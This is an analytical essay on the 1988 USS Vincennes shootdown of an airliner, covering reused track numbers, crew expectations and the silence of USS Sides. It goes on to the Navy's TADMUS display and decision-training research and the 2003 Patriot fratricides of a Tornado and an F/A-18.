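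The large screens in front of Rogers showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude as it changed. Someone had to read that from a small panel of figures on an individual console. Rogers did not normally use his own, because he thought his operators read theirs better. His air-warfare adviser had one directly in front of him and, by Crist's account, a quick look would have shown him that the altitude was increasing. The adviser passed the report on without checking, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew and thought reliable.

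Rogers had placed this adviser, his best air-warfare officer, beside him for the Gulf deployment and also made him responsible for talking to the task force by radio. That left an inexperienced officer in the post that normally coordinated air defence. Crist thought the change had removed a second check on reports from the consoles. In the final minute and a half, the inexperienced officer also struggled with the firing sequence. He repeatedly pressed "engage" while the system was prompting him to select a weapon, and a colleague pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times before the order went through.

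The three officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have settled the decision, because an aircraft at that distance could have attacked even while climbing. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in his computers. Crowe's argument is the weakest of the three, because Fogarty also found that altitude was one of the most useful signs of harmless intent in the crowded Gulf, where identification codes and air routes proved little.

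Fogarty could not fully explain the reports. He suggested that the coordinator had called out shrinking distances that others took for altitudes, or had confused the two figures himself. He also found that some of the crew were remembering readings from after the missiles hit. One controller recalled 7,800 feet at six miles, which matches the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after impact. Several shipmates remembered the same altitude, and the ship's report that afternoon gave it as the altitude before firing.

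### The reuse of track number 4474

*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, presents Rogers's alternative explanation, based on interviews with him. Ships sharing a data link draw track numbers from separate blocks, and the Vincennes had numbered the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides detected the same aircraft and, according to Rogers, mistakenly gave it a number from outside the Sides's block, 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and returned 4474 to the list of unused numbers. This was normal, and the system did not alert operators when it happened.

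The destroyer USS Spruance then happened to assign track number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. The British destroyer HMS Manchester brought that track into the Vincennes's picture when it joined the link. The airliner was now track 4131, but Rogers remembered asking, at about the 20-mile point, "What is 4474 doing?" In his account, somebody typed the four digits on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and so read out the details of the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

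The tapes confirm much of this. They record the change of track number at 06:48 and the arrival of a friendly strike aircraft numbered 4474 at 06:51. In the next minute, an operator at a fire control console selected track 4474 for five seconds. That aircraft was 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. At least one person on the Vincennes was therefore looking at the wrong aircraft during the critical period, though the tapes contain no recording of Rogers's question or of any answer.

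Dotterway plotted 15 readings from the system's data and found that one, from track 4474, did not fit the rest. The correlation between altitude and distance was −0.293 with that reading and −0.997 without it. The second figure is close to a straight line, as expected for a single aircraft climbing as it approaches. She concluded that the data supported Rogers and that stress mattered less than the Navy had thought. The calculation separates two aircraft, but the position of track 4474 had already shown that they were separate. It cannot show that the crew's reports of a descent came from the aircraft on track 4474.

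Speed is better evidence for Rogers. The tapes never show the airliner going faster than 385 knots, but the identification supervisor remembered 445, a radio operator remembered 450, and the ship's report that afternoon gave 445. Those figures are close to the A-6's 448, and confusing distance with altitude would not produce them.

Other details fit Rogers's account badly. The one recorded look at track 4474 would have shown an altitude higher than the airliner's and a distance of 110 miles, which should have looked wrong. The system dropped that track 40 seconds later, before the first report of a descent, by Fogarty's timing. Some crew members remembered the descent starting earlier, between 25 and 20 miles, which would fit Rogers's account. But the coordinator, who made most of the reports, recalled noticing the change to 4131 while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away.

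Fogarty's report includes the entries about 4474 in its timeline but does not connect them with the descent. It rules out a "track crossover" on the grounds that no two aircraft shared the number 4131. This does not address Rogers's complaint that two aircraft had the number 4474 one after the other. Roberts, who supervised Dotterway's thesis, reports in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992) that Rogers said the investigators were briefed on the mix-up. As far as she could tell, they never fully worked it into their findings.

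Cox, writing 30 years after the event, presents the exchange about track 4474 as fact, which is firmer than the evidence allows. The abstract of *The vincennes incident* (Roberts and Dotterway, 1995) calls the transposed numbers one possible explanation. The number was certainly reused, and somebody certainly looked at the wrong track. This plausibly gave the crew a false speed and perhaps a first suggestion of a dive. It does not explain why the coordinator kept reporting a descent for the last few miles, after track 4474 had gone and while his own console showed the airliner climbing.

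### What the crew expected to see

To explain the coordinator's error, Fogarty consulted a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps and adopted their term "scenario fulfillment." He thought the coordinator, once convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 on an attack run, had unconsciously distorted the figures to fit. Psychologists usually use the term "confirmation bias" for a milder effect, in which people look for evidence that agrees with what they already believe and discount the rest. Scenario fulfillment goes further because it requires a trained operator to misread a number.

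The crew had several reasons to suspect an attack by an Iranian fighter. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas eight days earlier, and another American cruiser had warned one away the day before. Intelligence reports predicted an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during a battle in April, and an Iranian patrol plane to the west was flying as if to guide an attacker. All of this evidence was real, and it justified considering a fighter more likely.

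Rogers later listed 16 reasons for judging the aircraft hostile, but some were neutral facts that should not have counted as evidence. Among these were that the aircraft was heading straight for his ship, had not answered and was giving off no radar signals. An airliner on that route would also have headed for the ship. The task force expected neither Iranian military aircraft nor airliners to answer on the military frequency. A fighter could fly with its radar off, and the ship did not detect an airliner's weather radar at that angle either. Each of these facts was about as likely with an airliner as with a fighter, so each had a likelihood ratio near 1, and even ten such facts would barely change the odds.

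The task force's orders warned that a suicide attacker would probably seem to be operating normally until the moment of attack. The warning was reasonable, but a crew that applied it freely could not take any routine behaviour as reassurance.

Roberts gives some reasons to doubt the psychological account. According to Rogers, the medical team wrote that it was "highly implausible" for five or more people at separate displays to share the same misperception. Five psychologists who testified to Congress that October instead blamed predictable failures of judgment under stress, though they had worked from the official reports without visiting the ship. The medical team's argument assumes that the crew members had each read the descent for themselves. Crowe was not sure they had, and at least one man who reported a large drop in height was at a console with no altitude reading, so he must have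 heard it from someone else. A single misreading, repeated loudly to people who expected an attack, could have produced the other reports.

Everyone on board also knew what had happened to USS Stark. In May 1987 the frigate's crew learned from an American radar aircraft that an Iraqi fighter was approaching, but they did not defend the ship in time, and two missiles killed 37 sailors in what the Navy regarded as a mistaken attack. The military then revised its rules to stress that commanders need not wait to be fired on and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. Fogarty listed the Stark among the influences on Rogers's decision.

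The Stark's crew gave too little weight to a real threat, and the crew of the Vincennes gave too much to an imaginary one. Telling captains to fire sooner makes the first error less common but the second more common, unless they also get better at telling a fighter from an airliner. As a crude illustration, suppose that only lives count, that the aircraft is either an attacker who would kill 37 sailors or an airliner carrying 290 people, and that firing prevents the attack. Firing then saves lives on average only if the captain is at least 89% sure of an attack. If the attack would kill 290 sailors, the threshold falls to 50%. A captain's readiness to fire should depend heavily on which of these attacks he has in mind. The revised rules dealt mainly with the danger to the ship.

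### What USS Sides did not pass on

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and had its own radar contact with the airliner. The ship's crew saw the aircraft climb, and two of them thought it was an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims on the hajj. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember being told. An observer described growing excitement and yelling in the Sides's control room about a commercial aircraft around the time the Vincennes was preparing to fire.

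The captain of the Sides, Commander David Carlson, had been told that the contact was an F-14. Cox writes that Carlson had his missile radar pointed at it, since a fighter pilot would probably have received a warning and reacted, but the contact did not react. Carlson judged it to be a civil airliner but did not transmit his opinion, because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture than he did. In a later account from the U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study*, Carlson reflects that track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

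The 1988 investigation is a little less flattering to him. It records that he assessed the contact as a "non-threat", partly because its course would not bring it close to the Sides and partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He then turned to the Iranian patrol plane. His reasons would be odd if he was already certain the contact was an airliner, so his recollection may have become more definite once he knew what it was. He also noted the aircraft's rising altitude and lack of emissions, and those observations were correct and useful at the time.

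Carlson correctly believed that the Vincennes had the better radar, but he wrongly inferred that its crew knew better than he did what the aircraft was. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which still required human judgment. In Lee and See's terms, Carlson's trust lacked functional specificity because he extended it from tracking, which the cruiser did superbly, to identification, where it had no special advantage. The Sides had also just come under Rogers's tactical command, which probably made it harder for Carlson to contradict him.

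The data link could not make up for Carlson's silence, because the Vincennes had reporting responsibility for track 4131. The other ships received its version of the track, and the Sides's own readings stayed on the Sides. A short voice message that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civil code would have given Rogers evidence from a different radar and from people who hadn't spent three minutes listening to reports of an F-14. He might still have fired, but this was the only independent check available to him that would have taken just a few seconds.

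### "Performed as designed"

Crowe stated in his endorsement that Aegis "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate. The tapes support this, showing that the radar measured the climb correctly and the main computer recorded the right transponder code. The maintenance faults that Fogarty's team found did not contribute to the shootdown.

Crowe also asked for design changes in the same endorsement. He and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, had visited a replica of the Aegis control room and watched a partial reconstruction. It seemed to their "inexperienced eyes" that the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crowe wanted the vital data on the large screen so that commanders would not have to keep looking from one display to another, and he suggested marking aircraft there as "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty recommended an option to display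 altitude on the large screen and a query area that would follow the selected track.

These requests fit awkwardly with the praise. A system can perform as designed and still leave the query area in place when the selected symbol moves away, change a track's number without alerting anyone, and omit altitude from the large screen. Crowe's phrase means that no component broke, but it doesn't address whether a tired operator in the middle of a gun battle could be expected to get the right answer from the system in the time he had.

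Neither Fogarty nor Crist asked for a warning when the system changed a track's number or reissued an old one, presumably because the official inquiry had not treated that as a cause. Both also called for research on how stress affects crews, and the Navy later funded a long programme of work on displays and training. As a more immediate step, Fogarty wanted missile exercises to include target drones flying like airliners, with civil codes, close to simulated enemies. The Vincennes had practised for the Gulf against 17 attacking aircraft amid ordinary air traffic, but its crew had told friend from foe mainly by mode IV, an IFF reply that only friendly military aircraft could give.

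## The Navy's redesign of displays and training after the Vincennes

The research that Fogarty and Crist asked for became Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The Office of Naval Research funded the programme, which ran for about nine years. Joan Johnston, one of its researchers, recalls in Arcadia Cognerati's *why high functioning teams fail with dr joan johnston* that TADMUS grew out of a congressional investigation of the shootdown and covered combat system design and crew training. The researchers built a prototype display and several training courses, and tried both on naval officers in simulators.

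The researchers began by watching experienced officers handle simulated air contacts with the Navy's existing displays. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and attributed one aircraft's past actions to another. Some kept their first judgement of a contact for the whole scenario, whatever they learned later.

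These errors closely resemble those on the Vincennes, even though nobody was firing at the officers in the laboratory. Overloaded memory can apparently make an officer mistake a climb for a descent without the deeper distortion that Fogarty's medical advisers proposed, but the laboratory findings can't settle what happened in 1988.

However, most of the recorded errors were failures to act. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, mentions defensive measures that officers never took and rules of engagement they did not follow. The crew of the Stark had also failed to act, so the designers were trying to correct two opposite tendencies with one display.

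### The prototype display, part by part

The display was for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons and sensors on the captain's behalf. The designers left the data unfiltered and the decisions to the officers, partly because officers who tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before engaging a contact. The computer did label each contact a threat or a non-threat. Both papers thank a Will Rogers, presumably the former captain of the Vincennes, for his help.

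Each time an officer selected an aircraft, one panel plotted its altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its path. The plot also showed where the aircraft could fire from and how far the ship's weapons could reach. With older displays, an officer had to remember the last altitude and speed and compare them with the current ones. On the Vincennes, Rogers heard that the airliner was descending when it was climbing, and the plot would have shown its path sloping upwards. Anyone who called up track 4474 would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away, which might have exposed the mix-up over that number. Neither paper describes a warning for a changed or reused track number. A revised display has an arrow for rising, level or falling altitude, much as Crowe had suggested.

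A second panel compared eight properties of the contact, such as its electronic emissions, with typical values for threats and for non-threats. Coloured squares marked each property as a fit, a misfit or unknown. Pointing at a square showed details, for instance that the emissions came from a radar carried by the F-1 fighter, which could be armed with Exocet missiles. The comparison addresses the mistake of counting neutral facts as signs of hostility, as Rogers did when he listed the airliner's course towards his ship as one. But officers disliked the panel and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it from the revised version.

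The most ambitious part was the "basis for assessment" panel, which the designers intended for contacts that fit no familiar pattern. It showed the computer's assessment, the evidence for and against it, the assumptions an officer would have to accept, and what information was missing. The officer could also switch to a rival assessment to see how well the same facts supported it. For example, calling a contact a threat might require assuming that it carried a weapon, and Morrison and colleagues suggest that the officer could then send a friendly aircraft to look.

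Hutchins and colleagues justify this layout with earlier research on bias. People tend to form a few explanations from early data and find it hard to add others, even when later data contradict the first ones. Army intelligence analysts showed less confirmation bias when a display explicitly showed the uncertainty about enemy positions.

The evidence against an F-14 was scattered on the Vincennes, and the panel could have put the civil code and the climb under one heading. It would not have counted the talk of F-14s on the internal circuit as sensor evidence, however many people repeated it. But the military code that the identification supervisor saw would presumably have appeared as support for an F-14, and nothing in the papers suggests that the panel would have shown that this reply probably came from the airfield.

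Two other parts dealt with workload. A list ranked contacts by urgency, so that officers absorbed in one problem, as Rogers was in the gun battle, would notice another. A chart showed the distances at which each planned response to a contact would be useful, and which responses the crew had already made. The chart is more useful for preventing an error like the Stark's than one like the Vincennes's, because it prompts officers to act on time but cannot establish whether a contact is an enemy.

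### What the test with eight teams measured

Eight experienced teams, each built around a captain and a tactical action officer, tried the prototype in a simulated combat information centre. Each team ran four peacekeeping scenarios crowded with ambiguous contacts, two with the Navy's usual displays alone and two with the prototype added. The researchers varied the order between teams and gave every team training and two practice scenarios first.

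At set times the researchers asked each team which contacts mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the prototype named significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks but not at the late one, perhaps because the important contacts were obvious by then. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

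The effect on conversation is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, teams sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the tactical situation. According to its results section, teams exchanged less sensor data by voice, but the overall rate of clarifications did not differ. A smaller share of those clarifications concerned altitude, speed, emissions and identity.

Morrison and colleagues do not report how often teams attacked, or nearly attacked, harmless contacts, which is a serious gap for a programme that began with the shooting down of an airliner. A team that had become readier to defend itself against everything would also have scored better on defensive action. The claim that the evidence panel prevents mistaken attacks is based on the officers' ratings, and an officer may sincerely but wrongly believe that the panel would have stopped him.

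The teams warned contacts, or pointed fire-control radar at them, about as often with the prototype as without it. Morrison and colleagues suggest that commanders with a good picture of the situation might reasonably hold back from these provocative steps. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after finding no difference, and they might also have interpreted an increase as a good result.

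The researchers also could not measure the parts of the display separately, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from the evidence panel. Officers said the panel helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time. But the panel was in the lower half of the screen, and observers noted that officers mostly used the upper half, which held the contact's current data, its history and the chart of responses. Some of the benefit may have come simply from having an extra screen with well-arranged figures.

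### Imagining that the assessment is wrong

A display can show the counter-evidence, but officers still have to interpret it. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, of the research company Cognitive Technologies, developed training for that step. They based it on officers' accounts of nine real incidents in which the officers had to decide whether to engage an unidentified contact (*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, 1998).

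In one incident, an aircraft appeared close to an American ship in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. It headed for the ship, did not respond to a radio warning and then began to circle. The tactical action officer tried to explain this as an attack and concluded that the pilot's radar must have failed. The captain thought it was an American aircraft with a broken radio, trying to fly the triangular pattern that identified returning friendly aircraft and doing a "spectacularly lousy job" of it. Both explanations required broken equipment, but an attacker with a failed radar was unlikely to circle in plain view. The captain correctly decided that the aircraft was friendly, but kept weapons ready in case he was wrong.

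The training teaches officers a routine for testing an assessment. They build a story around it, covering what should have happened before, what should be happening now and what should come next. They then check the story against the facts, judge how many unlikely assumptions it needs, and plan for the possibility that it is wrong. A complete story of an attack also has to explain why the enemy would attack now, why it chose this ship and this kind of aircraft, and how the aircraft found its target. Less experienced officers tended to look only at speed, altitude, distance and heading.

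To expose hidden assumptions, an instructor tells the officers that an infallible crystal ball has shown their assessment to be wrong. The officers must explain how their observations could still be true. The instructor then rules out each explanation they give and asks for another. A class might first have to explain how two Iranian fighters circling in broad daylight could be planning an attack, and then how they could be harmless. Cohen and colleagues report that after about half an hour of practice, officers start looking for alternative explanations without the crystal ball.

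Applied to the Vincennes, the crystal ball method would have officers assume that the aircraft was not an F-14 and explain where the military code had come from. One possible answer is that another aircraft sent it. An officer who thought of that would have recognized the result of the coordinator's new query, which returned only the civil code, as evidence for it.

Cohen and colleagues' comparison of stories works much like Bayes's rule, although they reject the calculation of probabilities as a model for officers because nobody can picture or plan for an aircraft that is 70% hostile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attack story in the Gulf of Sidra needs a failed radar (1 chance in 50) and a pilot who would circle anyway (1 in 20), which gives 1 in 1,000. The friendly story needs a failed radio (1 in 50) and a badly flown triangle (1 in 5), which gives 1 in 250. Both are improbable,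 but the facts favour a friendly aircraft by 4 to 1. The arithmetic also shows a danger in the method, because an officer who is good at inventing explanations can defend an attack story against any amount of contrary evidence unless he also keeps track of how unlikely those explanations are.

The training also teaches officers to stop deliberating and act at once unless the risk of delay is acceptable, an error would be serious, and the situation is unusual. Junior officers tended to stop deliberating once the ship came within the textbook range of the contact's weapons. Experienced officers found more time by asking how close this enemy had come before firing in the past, and what a pilot would have to do before launching a weapon.

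### Two tests of the training

Cohen and colleagues tested the course at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island, and at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. In Newport, 40 officers trained for 90 minutes while 20 others heard a lecture on problem-solving and discussed their jobs. In Monterey, 35 officers, only about half of them from the Navy, trained over two longer sessions, with no comparison group.

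Before and after the training, each officer worked alone through a simulated scenario that stopped three times for written questions. The main results were:

| Measure | Newport: untrained, trained | Monterey: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting facts noticed at each stop | 0.9, 1.4 | 1.6, 2.6 |
| Explanations offered for them | 0.40, 0.68 (not significant) | 2.57, 3.25 |
| Alternative assessments | 3.3, 3.6 (not significant) | 2.7, 3.8 |
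| Agreement with the expert, in the one scenario at each school where it changed | 43%, 77% | 60%, 81% (significant at the first stop only) |

In the Newport scenario where agreement improved, an approaching aircraft might have been on a search-and-rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. Untrained officers leaned towards sending fighters and pointing fire-control radar at it, while trained officers leaned towards offering help, as the expert did. Neither difference quite reached statistical significance, but the scenario is closer to the Vincennes problem than anything in the display test.

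The gains in conflicting facts and explanations are less impressive than they look, because the questions tested exactly the skills that the course taught. All the officers answered the same questions, so this does not account for the difference in Newport. In Monterey, some of the improvement may have come from taking the test a second time. Accuracy meant agreement with one retired officer, who had also designed the scenarios. At each school, it improved in one scenario and did not change in the other. The officers couldn't fire, manoeuvre or consult anyone, and they wrote their answers while the simulated aircraft stood still.

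The trained officers' confidence rose by 12.5% in Newport and 20% in Monterey, though neither change was quite significant. In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues report no loss of confidence in a later test for the Army. These results answer the worry that officers who learn to doubt will become indecisive. They don't show that training improved calibration, because the naval studies did not compare each officer's confidence with how often that officer was right.

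### Stress training, debriefing and what reached ships

The rest of the training prepared crews to think under pressure. In one approach, they practised simple skills until these became automatic, which left more attention for judgement. Such practice might have helped the officer on the Vincennes who repeatedly pressed the wrong button in the last minute and a half. The practice scenarios were also deliberately stressful, with many contacts, little time and ambiguous information.

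The Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme left stress management out of the training for its planned final experiment. The experiment, which Johnston, Paris and Smith set out in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, would combine the display with training for six-person teams. All the programme's courses together would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so the researchers gave priority to decision making and teamwork over stress management, which accounted for 11 of the 77 learning objectives they had identified.

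Teamwork training relied heavily on the debriefing. After a practice run, an instructor used the prototype display to replay the scenario and paused it at moments that teams often mishandled. In one such moment, an aircraft was close enough to fire but still in its own country's airspace, where the rules did not allow the ship to warn it. The team then discussed how well its members had exchanged information, communicated, supported one another and taken the lead. They had to recall specific examples, good and bad. After the next run, the officer playing the captain led the discussion himself.

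Those habits matter for errors that a better screen cannot reveal. An officer told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody asked him why he thought so. In a good debriefing after a similar exercise, the team would identify both that failure to ask and the adviser's decision to pass on a report without checking it.

*Guided team self-correction* (2008) tested this kind of debriefing on Navy command and control teams against the more usual method, which reviews events in order with less participation. In the first study, of 25 teams, those using the new method developed a more accurate understanding of teamwork. In the second, of 13 teams, those using it worked together better and got better results. This is some of the programme's best evidence because it compares two ways of debriefing and measures performance as well as knowledge. But it concerns teamwork in general and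 does not show that a team would know which track to distrust.

Debriefing also has the clearest connection to ships. Johnston and colleagues say that a separate research programme refined the method for shipboard instructors. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced computer course that came out of TADMUS when budget cuts and smaller crews were pushing the Navy to train more at sea. Their account is better evidence of what the Navy wanted to do than of how many crews used the course.

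The prototype display seems to have stayed in the laboratory. Two years after the first results, *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1998) said that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train their users. *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Schmorrow) recommended fixes for the system's usability problems. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher) later proposed guidelines for a threat assessment display, based on further studies of how officers judge aircraft. None of these papers records the Navy installing the prototype on a ship. Some of its features may have influenced later consoles, but that would not mean that crews had the evidence panel itself.

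### When the evidence itself is fabricated

The TADMUS scenarios included real aircraft that might be disguising their intentions. The published accounts of the tests do not describe giving officers fabricated sensor data, so whether the display and the training would help against it can only be inferred from their design.

The evidence panel sorted facts by whether they supported an assessment of threat, non-threat or unknown, so it had no way to show that there might be no aircraft at all. If an adversary had created a track with a hostile speed, course and radar signature, the panel would have listed three facts in favour of a threat. An officer might have taken these as independent evidence, although all three depended on one deception.

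An attacker can also pose as an airliner by transmitting a civil code and following an air route. A panel designed to protect airliners would prominently display both as evidence that the aircraft is harmless. Telling officers to give more weight to such evidence would help a crew in Rogers's position but hurt a crew facing this attacker.

Track history should help officers spot carelessly fabricated tracks. If a false aircraft appears in mid-air or turns impossibly fast, the plot keeps a visible record of it, so the officer does not have to remember it. A fabricated track that climbs and turns like a real aircraft would look genuine, and its smooth history might even make it more convincing.

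The crystal ball exercise has the same weakness as the panel, because officers must accept the observations as true and question only the conclusion. An instructor could easily change this by having them explain how the radar track, the transponder code and the report from another ship could all be on the screen if there were no aircraft, or if the aircraft were somewhere else. Officers would soon have to ask which of those items came from separate sensors, which the usual exercise never requires.

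The current training offers some protection because it teaches officers to look beyond the track. In Monterey, the share of arguments based on a contact's past and present movements fell from 61% to 51%, as officers thought more about motive, opportunity and whether the target made sense. It is harder to fabricate a reason for a country to send a lone aircraft past a more valuable ship than to fabricate a track, although an adversary can wait for a crisis in which the motive already exists.

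Doubts about the data would probably be most useful in the panel's list of assumptions. The list could include "this reply came from this aircraft" and "these two reports came from different sensors", which would have been relevant to the stray military code in 1988 as well as to a deliberate deception. The computer could fill in these lines only if the system had recorded where each item came from. If it had not, the officer would still see that the assessment depended on something nobody had checked, and could send an aircraft to look, as Morrison and colleagues proposed for a contact that might be armed.

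## The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq, 2003

The Navy designed its new displays and courses for officers who misread accurate data. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the U.S. Army's Patriot air defence system gave its crews wrong data. Its software labelled a British Tornado bomber as an incoming missile, and ten days later it reported a ballistic missile that did not exist while an American F/A-18 was flying nearby. Patriot missiles destroyed both aircraft, killing three airmen. The military calls a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces fratricide.

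### Automatic and semi-automatic fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers watch radar scopes. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, Bertuccelli (2004) describes a tactical control officer who identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant who fires the missile. A battalion command post supervises several batteries.

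The software compares each track's flight path, speed and IFF reply with stored criteria, then labels the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. In semi-automatic mode the system recommends targets but fires only when a soldier authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless a soldier stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists identification as a separate setting that crews can also automate, so a soldier who authorises a shot in semi-automatic mode may be relying on a label that nobody has checked.

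Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on Patriot and similar systems, much of it as an Army psychologist, and argues that the mode did not suit Patriot's job. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and the software is much more likely to mislabel a track. The mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

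In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army was very pleased with the results. CSET notes that by 2002 official guidance had made automatic mode the default, because ballistic missiles leave so little time to decide. Bertuccelli estimates that a crew needed 50 to 100 seconds from detection to launch, while an Iraqi Al Samoud missile flew for three or four minutes. By those figures, soldiers had enough time to authorise a shot at a single missile, but hardly enough for a salvo.

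### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the second began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

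The Patriot software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, and were so broad that a bomber descending towards its own base met them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A reply in mode 4, the encrypted military code, would have prevented the error. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Loading them would not have helped if the power failure disabled the whole transponder. The battery's communications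 equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had little information about what other aircraft were flying.

The crew treated the missing reply as a sign of a missile, but it was weak evidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, found that mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. If, hypothetically, one friendly flight in 50 failed to reply, that would be about 820 of the coalition's roughly 41,000 sorties.

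The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says it had less than ten seconds. They may be counting from different moments. The ministry believed that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because its flight path was changing and the software would have reclassified it. The crew could have waited for that if it had a minute, but probably not if it had less than ten seconds.

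It is also unclear whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. The ministry describes the crew launching the missile, and CSET says that in some of the 2003 incidents a soldier confirmed a wrong label in semi-automatic mode. But Bertuccelli wrote in 2004 that the shootdowns were believed to have happened in automatic mode. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators found no negligence because the crew had followed existing procedures and rules.

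Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy missile site and destroyed it with a missile, though nobody was hurt. Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired again. Hawley explains that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This gave people time to check a track, but it also made returning a launcher to ready the decision to fire, although "ready" suggests only preparation.

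Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back from central Iraq to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion command post, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected the track and concluded that it was under attack. The matching reports made the soldiers at all three posts "increasingly confident".

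The battalion's tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired, killing White.

Riggs (2004) had already reported a similar order in *Blue On Blue*, citing unnamed Army sources. Riggs was a Texas television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion. His sources said two missiles left the launchers before anyone could open the page of track data that showed the target's speed.

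Other accounts describe a more deliberate decision. According to Central Command's summary, the command post ordered the launch. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, which says an operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire, but none describes anyone checking the track properly first. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which may be why the question remains unsettled.

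Hawley also gave two different accounts of what the crews were seeing. In 2007 he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so the track would have been real but misidentified. In 2017 he wrote that it was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. In that account, the interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist, switched on its own seeker and found White's aircraft instead.

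*An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, by the MIT physicist Postol, suggests that interference between radars could have created ghost targets. When two similar radars track the same aircraft, one may pick up the other's pulses and calculate a false target from them. MIT Technology Review adds that the software might then have associated the ghosts with real aircraft nearby, in which case each of Hawley's descriptions would be partly right. This remains a hypothesis, but it fits Hawley's later account.

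Whether a careful crew could have caught the error depends on which account is correct. If the software mislabeled an aircraft's track as a missile, the crew should have been able to spot the mistake from the speed reading, but if interference created the track, its speed might have looked right for a missile. Agreement between the batteries would also have been much weaker evidence if interference between their radars produced both reports, just as the agreement of four command posts was weak evidence in 1979.

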